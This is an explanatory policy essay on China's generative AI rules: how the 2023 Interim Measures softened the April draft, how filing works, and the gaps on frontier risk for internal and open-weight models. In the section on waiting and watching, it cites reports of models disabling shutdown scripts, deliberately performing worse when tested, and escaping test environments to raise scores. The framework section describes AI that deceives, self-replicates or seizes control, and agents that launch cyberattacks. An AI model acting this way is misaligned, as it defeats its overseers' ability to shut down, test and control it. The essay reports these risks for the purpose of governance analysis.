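According to Daily Sabah's *China's Baidu, others make ChatGPT-like bots publicly available*, companies could run only small public tests until the rules took effect, but products for businesses needed no prior approval. On 30 August 2023, Bloomberg's *Baidu Among First Firms to Win China Approval for AI Models* reported that the CAC had "green-lit" a handful of firms. In the state newspaper China Daily, Fan (2023) likewise wrote in *AI-powered LLMs now open to public* that companies opened their models "after receiving approvals". Regulators also acted against services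 outside the system, and around the start of August Apple removed more than a hundred ChatGPT-like apps from its Chinese store.

Zhang therefore calls the assessment a licensing requirement, and in 2024 described China as the only country to have one for such services. Lawyers Zhang cites found the review slower and more demanding than earlier assessments of online services. Such a requirement seems to conflict with the 2019 business-environment regulations, which forbid agencies to use filing as a disguised licence.

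In *Chinese Regulators Give AI Firms a Helping Hand* (2023), Zhang counted eight companies with approval two weeks after the rules took effect. Jiemian News' *China approves 11 LLMs under new AI Regulations* reports eleven models in the first batch, and Sun and Zeng count eleven companies by 4 September. Some of these companies may have filed voluntarily to reduce their legal risk, since nobody had published a test for which services could influence public opinion.

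The system has since grown quickly. By the end of 2025, 748 services had completed filing, 446 of them that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) put the total at 988 by the end of June 2026. The latest official count, in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), is 1,245 by 31 October 2026. Providers added 257 filings between July and October, more than in the first half of the year. Another 955 applications had registered with local offices, the simpler route for products that call a model already on file.

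These totals show that applicants can complete the filing process, but not how strict it is, because the notices list only completed filings and omit the number of refusals, withdrawals and pending applications. The category of "public-opinion services" also seems to have become broad, since the latest batch included AI that runs on phones.

The assessment now has more detailed criteria, set out in a national standard on basic safety requirements for generative AI services that took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote an introduction to a translation of the standard, *Cybersecurity Technology*. In it, CSET doubted that regulators could enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies were competing so hard and replacing models so fast.

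### Why the text changed

The CAC has not explained the differences. Its official questions and answers on the Interim Measures do not mention the April draft. They give three reasons for making rules at all: to carry out the instructions of Xi Jinping and the party leadership, to help the technology develop healthily while dealing with problems such as false information and bias, and to implement existing laws. The most useful clue comes from a meeting of the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, on 28 April, while the CAC was still collecting comments. The Politburo called for attention to general-purpose AI, an "innovation ecosystem" and the prevention of risk, which gave the CAC a political reason to soften its text before the vote on 23 May.

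The technical changes most likely came from industry comments. Sun and Zeng write that Baidu, Xiaomi, SenseTime, YITU, Megvii, CloudWalk and research institutes tied to the industry ministry appear to have influenced the revision. They infer this from similarities between public statements and later edits, which isn't proof. But engineers would have objected to a requirement to guarantee truth and to a three-month deadline, and Duan and colleagues also attribute the revisions to public feedback.

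Zhang puts more weight on the six agencies. Three of them, the science ministry, the industry ministry and the NDRC, have the job of promoting AI, and Zhang sees the final text as a compromise, after intense negotiations, in which supporters of development prevailed. The additions fit these agencies' interests. The new Articles 5 and 6 cover applications, shared computing power and public training data, and Article 1 now cites the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress, which the science ministry mainly oversees. But the negotiations left no public record, and the six also included the police ministry and the broadcasting regulator, neither of which had an obvious interest in looser rules. The CAC's leadership also approved the measures seven weeks before the date on the joint order, so at least some of the softening may have happened inside the CAC.

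The weak economy may well have made officials more receptive to business, but it explains less of the detail, because it cannot explain why they changed some clauses and not others. Zhang notes that investors had lost confidence after the platform crackdown, which had cut more than a trillion dollars from the market value of Chinese technology companies, and that youth unemployment passed 20 percent in June 2023. The June figure and the premier's meeting with platform companies on 12 July came too late to influence the May vote, although the slump had started earlier in the year.

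Rivalry with the United States is most visible in Article 6. American export controls had restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, and the article mentions chips twice, among the technologies it encourages Chinese developers to create and among the products it encourages them to use. The draft's Article 3, the source of much of Article 6, had supported algorithms, frameworks and "secure and reliable" software but did not mention chips. The China Project observed that sharing computing power also helps companies that cannot buy enough of it. The day after publication, the legal scholar Zhang Linghan expressed the general mood in a headline that Angela Huyue Zhang translates as "Failure to Develop Is the Greatest Insecurity".

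Of these explanations, comments and agency bargaining best account for the actual wording. The economy and the rivalry made senior officials more willing to accept it.

### What Article 3 did

Article 3 commits the state to giving development and security equal weight, to encouraging innovation, and to "inclusive and prudent" as well as "classified and graded" supervision of generative AI services. The softer clauses don't depend on this article, because each takes effect through its own wording. Without Article 3, providers' duty on data quality would still be only to take effective measures, and most business tools would still fall outside the rules.

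The principle did not dictate those terms as existing law either, because Article 55 already required the CAC to regulate new technology inclusively and prudently when it wrote the strict April draft. The agencies probably settled on easier terms first and then described them with an established phrase.

Article 3 could still influence later decisions. Zhang argues that its "cautious and tolerant" language discourages agencies and courts from being severe, and sees the quick approvals of August 2023 as evidence of a lenient attitude. But companies had already been testing their chatbots for months, which could explain the speed equally well. Zhang also accepts that an interim rule is a weak commitment. Despite Article 3, the CAC dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant products and removed over six million items of illegal information in the first phase of a 2026 campaign against misuse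 of AI, according to a July 2026 bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree.

The second half of the phrase, classified and graded supervision, has the clearest legal consequence. It means different rules for different types of service and levels of risk, and Article 16 requires the responsible departments to write such rules or guidelines. Duan and colleagues suggest that the European Union's draft AI Act, with its four tiers of risk, may have inspired the idea. A domestic origin is at least as plausible, since Article 6 uses the same Chinese words for sorting public data.

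At first the Measures made only one important distinction between services, based on whether they could influence public opinion. Rules for particular types came later, including measures on AI that imitates human companions, which took effect in July 2026. Grading by risk took even longer. According to Digital Policy Alert's *China*, the national cybersecurity standards committee opened a consultation on 15 July 2026 on a method for classifying and grading AI applications. This was three years after the CAC published Article 3.

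## What did the change mean for frontier risk?

The July 2023 revision removed very little protection against frontier risk, because the April draft had offered very little. Frontier risk means severe or irreversible harm from the most capable AI systems, such as help with a biological or cyber attack, or loss of human control. No article of the draft dealt with dangerous capabilities. It required providers to keep output truthful, lawful and politically acceptable, take responsibility for their training data, and file with the CAC before launch. The ban on content promoting terrorism or violence would have covered some requests for help with an attack, but a developer could have complied by filtering answers, without finding out what the model could do.

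The security assessment would not have revealed it either. Article 6 of the draft relied on a 2018 CAC procedure for forums, microblogs and similar services. That procedure checks whether the operator verifies users' identities, keeps logs and can stop illegal information from spreading.

The July text expressly exempts models that never reach the public, and the most natural reading of the draft's scope clause excludes them too. Even if the draft is read broadly, as covering research itself, a laboratory would have had almost nothing to comply with, because the main duties fell on "providers", which Article 5 defined as those who offer a service. But a broad reading would have given the CAC a claim to authority over internal research that it could have built on later, and the July exemption removed the basis for that claim.

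### Three models under the two texts

The table applies both texts to a public chatbot, a highly capable model that only its developer uses, and a model released as downloadable weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model on their own computers.

| Model | April draft | Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot | Assessment and filing before launch; guarantees on data and accuracy; real names; three months to prevent repeated banned output | Assessment and filing if it is a public-opinion service; effective measures on data and accuracy; removal, correction and reporting of illegal content; inspections |
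| Internal model | No duties on the natural reading; very few on the broad one | No duties, by express exclusion |
| Downloadable weights | Unclear, but the definition of "provider" could have covered the release | Probably no duties for the release itself; full duties for anyone who runs a public service on the weights |

The chatbot faces the most scrutiny, but its influence on public opinion, rather than its capability, triggers the assessment. A mediocre companion app with a large audience has to file, while a far more capable model that finds flaws in software and is sold only to businesses probably does not. Neither text mentions the computing power used in training or a model's scores on tests of ability. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

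A developer can train an internal model and use it for its own research without telling the CAC. Yet theft, misuse by staff and loss of control are possible before any release. Criminal and cybersecurity law would still apply if the model caused damage. The nearest thing to an advance check is the trial system of ethics review that the science ministry and nine other bodies introduced in late 2023, which covers research as well as products. It requires an extra expert review for a short list of projects, including algorithms that can mobilise public opinion and highly autonomous decision systems for settings with safety or health risks. An ethics committee could ask about dangerous capabilities, but the rules do not prescribe a test for them.

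Downloadable weights are the hardest case. The draft's definition of a provider included those who support others in generating content "through programmable interfaces and other means", which arguably covers publishing weights. The final definition mentions interfaces only as a way of providing a service, and a file of weights does not generate content by itself. In practice, most large Chinese developers also run a chatbot on the same model and file for the chatbot. But the duty to correct a model after illegal output, though workable for a chatbot, has little effect on weights that thousands of people have already copied.

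### Can regulators wait and watch when harm may be irreversible?

Angela Huyue Zhang, in a 2024 article on the promise and perils of China's AI regulation, warns that leniency could let rules fall so far behind the technology that accidents and even disasters follow. Inclusive and prudent regulation relies on waiting and watching, which works well if harm appears early, starts small and can be undone, as with bicycles left on pavements. The dangers of peer-to-peer lending were visible early, and regulators still could not prevent most of the losses. There might be no early warning with a model that helps someone make a pathogen. Its developer may not know about the ability until somebody uses it, and the first incident could be very large.

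Liu distinguishes regulators who wait until serious harm is likely from those who act when irreversible loss is merely possible. Liu was writing about platforms and facial recognition, but the distinction also applies to frontier AI, where the case for acting on possibility alone is stronger because a mistake could do far more harm.

Some of the danger is visible in advance, however. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), guidance from the national cybersecurity standards committee, describes models that disabled shutdown scripts to keep working. It also describes models that deliberately performed worse when they detected a test, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores. An observation period is meant to produce such warnings. But TC260 took these cases from industry reports, and neither the draft nor the Interim Measures would require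 a Chinese laboratory to report a similar event during internal testing.

Defenders can also point out that the 2017 model called for red lines set in advance, so it never left all regulation until later. TC260 keeps this idea in its first principle, which pairs tolerance for innovation with a safety "bottom line". Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, one of the bodies that drafted the framework, defended this combination in CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). In Li's account, regulatory sandboxes give developers room to make and correct mistakes, while regulators keep pace with the technology and test throughout. Companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators make spot checks.

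But a red line works only if someone can tell when a model has crossed it. Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technical support centre, acknowledged in the same report that regular professional testing was still missing in several areas, including poisoned training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. These tests are more basic than measuring whether a model could help a novice make a weapon.

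China does assess chatbots before their public launch, a check that many governments lack. Zhang calls this assessment a licensing requirement, and officials who can hold back a chatbot for its political answers could presumably hold one back for dangerous abilities. The CAC would only need to add tests to its existing approval system, so this is the most practical of the replies, but it helps only with the chatbot. An assessment at public launch comes too late for risks inside the laboratory, and a developer who publishes weights without running a service may not face one at all.

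Graded supervision could close these gaps in principle. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, argues that the strictness of safety measures should depend on the specific risks that developers and regulators identify as the technology advances, rather than on a fixed balance between safety and innovation. Article 3 of the Interim Measures already commits the state to grading, so strict tiers for the most capable models would not contradict the inclusive and prudent principle. But because this approach depends on identifying risks, regulators would still need some way to find them before a model is released.

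In March 2026, Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", according to Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China. He was speaking at the first meeting of a working group whose vice-chairs include people from the national computer emergency centre and a police research institute. His call is closer to precaution than to waiting and watching, and it suggests that some people near the regulators see the same problem.

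### What the standards committee added

The first Chinese rules for generative AI to mention extreme risks came from TC260 in February 2024. Its technical document TC260-003 set basic security requirements for generative AI services. One sentence in its general provisions directed providers to pay close attention to long-term risks and to be cautious with AI that might deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself. It also highlighted the use of generative AI to write malicious software or make biological or chemical weapons.

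The document was not a law, but it had practical force because providers had to assess themselves against it when they filed. Its 31 listed risks concern political content, discrimination, commercial violations, individual rights and accuracy, so a company could complete every required test without checking for any of the long-term risks. The document also required providers who build on another company's foundation model to use one already on file. This gives developers of open models some reason to file if they want Chinese businesses to use their work.

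TC260 then wrote a broader framework under the CAC's guidance and has revised it every September since. The *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) opens with the principle "Be inclusive and prudent to ensure safety". It covers frontier risks in some detail, including AI that lets non-experts design nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and AI that acquires outside resources, copies itself and tries to seize control from humans. It also tells developers to keep sensitive data on such weapons out of training sets.

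It also proposed registering AI systems whose "computing and reasoning capacities" reach a certain threshold, and systems used in specific sectors. This is the closest any of these documents comes to replacing the public-opinion trigger with one based on capability. TC260 did not give a figure for the threshold, and the CAC's filing system still uses the old trigger.

Version 2.0, released in September 2025, added a principle of preventing loss of control. Its new list of principles for trustworthy AI puts human control first and suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations (Sheehan and Singer, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, 2025). Version 2.0 also warned that AI could spread knowledge of weapons of mass destruction to terrorists, and it contained what Sheehan and Singer call the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open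 weights. They found its response to those risks unsatisfying because it only called for stronger assessment of how flaws pass from one model to others built on it.

The 2026 text strengthens both the inclusive and the prudent sides of the first principle. Officials are to use sandboxes and leave room for error. The list of risks that call for timely action, which previously covered national security, the public interest and individual rights, now also includes risks to human survival and development. TC260 also calls for research on shared norms for catastrophic risk, and warns that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement, possibly beyond what humans can foresee or control. Yet it still describes innovation as the first priority.

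TC260 devotes a separate risk-management appendix to agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools. It lists the risks of excessive permissions, plans that drift from the user's intention, hijacked tools and corrupted memory. It also warns that an agent with a legitimate task may start a cyberattack on its own to complete it.

None of the three versions is binding. Wen calls the latest a benchmark that regulators may follow, and Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into standards and rules faster than the United States would. The first version led to standards within a year, but when Sheehan and Singer wrote, the only ones in effect covered the labelling of AI-generated content. They see control of politically sensitive content as the main driver of China's binding AI rules so far. China has therefore addressed frontier risk much more in guidance than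 in law.

### The law in late 2026

The Interim Measures remain the main binding rules for generative AI, and the CAC was still filing services under them in October 2026. In October 2025, the national legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, effective January 2026. The article commits the state to supporting research, data and computing infrastructure, and to strengthening ethics rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision. According to AI Safety in China, the change is mainly a policy signal. It creates no new binding obligations for developers and does not directly address specific risks such as misuse for cyberattacks.

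A general AI law has been under discussion for more than three years. DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China’s Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023) notes that a few months after ChatGPT appeared, the State Council announced that it planned to work on one. On 3 November 2026, Wang Ruomeng, a deputy department head at the NDRC, briefed the press on plans to speed up comprehensive legislation, and Caixin noted that China still had no national law dedicated to AI. When the legislature ended a session three days later, Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) listed several new laws and the ratification of a treaty founding a World AI Cooperation Organization, but no AI law.

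Planned rules could eventually cover the internal model. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a summary of press reports, describes plans for safety standards that would apply from the development stage and for legislation covering data, computing power, algorithms and important applications. The reports give no timetable.

None of these instruments currently requires developers to test a model for dangerous capabilities before using or releasing it, so companies decide for themselves how much testing to do. In October 2026, ByteDance's research team Seed announced plans for an alignment and preparedness department. Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026) reports that it would be the first of its kind at a Chinese frontier laboratory. If so, China's other leading developers still had no comparable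 department more than three years after the Interim Measures.

### Open weights a few months behind

Defenders of the Interim Measures can no longer reasonably argue, as they could in 2023, that Chinese models are too weak for any of this to be urgent. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports on an evaluation of GLM-5.2, an open model from China's Z.ai that is only a few months behind leading American models in capability. Abilities that American companies offer behind safeguards may therefore soon be available to download. The standards committee, by comparison, took three years to open a consultation on how to grade AI applications.

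But the same evaluation found GLM-5.2 far behind on safety. TC260 acknowledges in its 2026 framework that users can remove or weaken an open model's safety mechanisms, and that the developer cannot repair every copy. Regulators can order a chatbot offline if a risk becomes clear during an observation period, but they cannot recall released weights.

Chinese leaders have so far accepted that. The Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, another open-weight model, on 16 July 2026. The next day, Xi Jinping urged an audience in Shanghai to seize a "historic opportunity to encourage open-source", The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) reports. Graham Webster, in Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models*, concludes that officials did not see the open release of Kimi K3 or two other leading models as an unacceptable risk. Webster adds that China benefits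 because open models put Chinese technology into workflows around the world, while American companies keep even their older models closed.

Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* expects that the government may introduce graded rules for releasing open-weight models. The rules would have little effect unless they applied before publication, so for the most capable open models the state would have to return to prior approval, which inclusive and prudent regulation was meant to replace.
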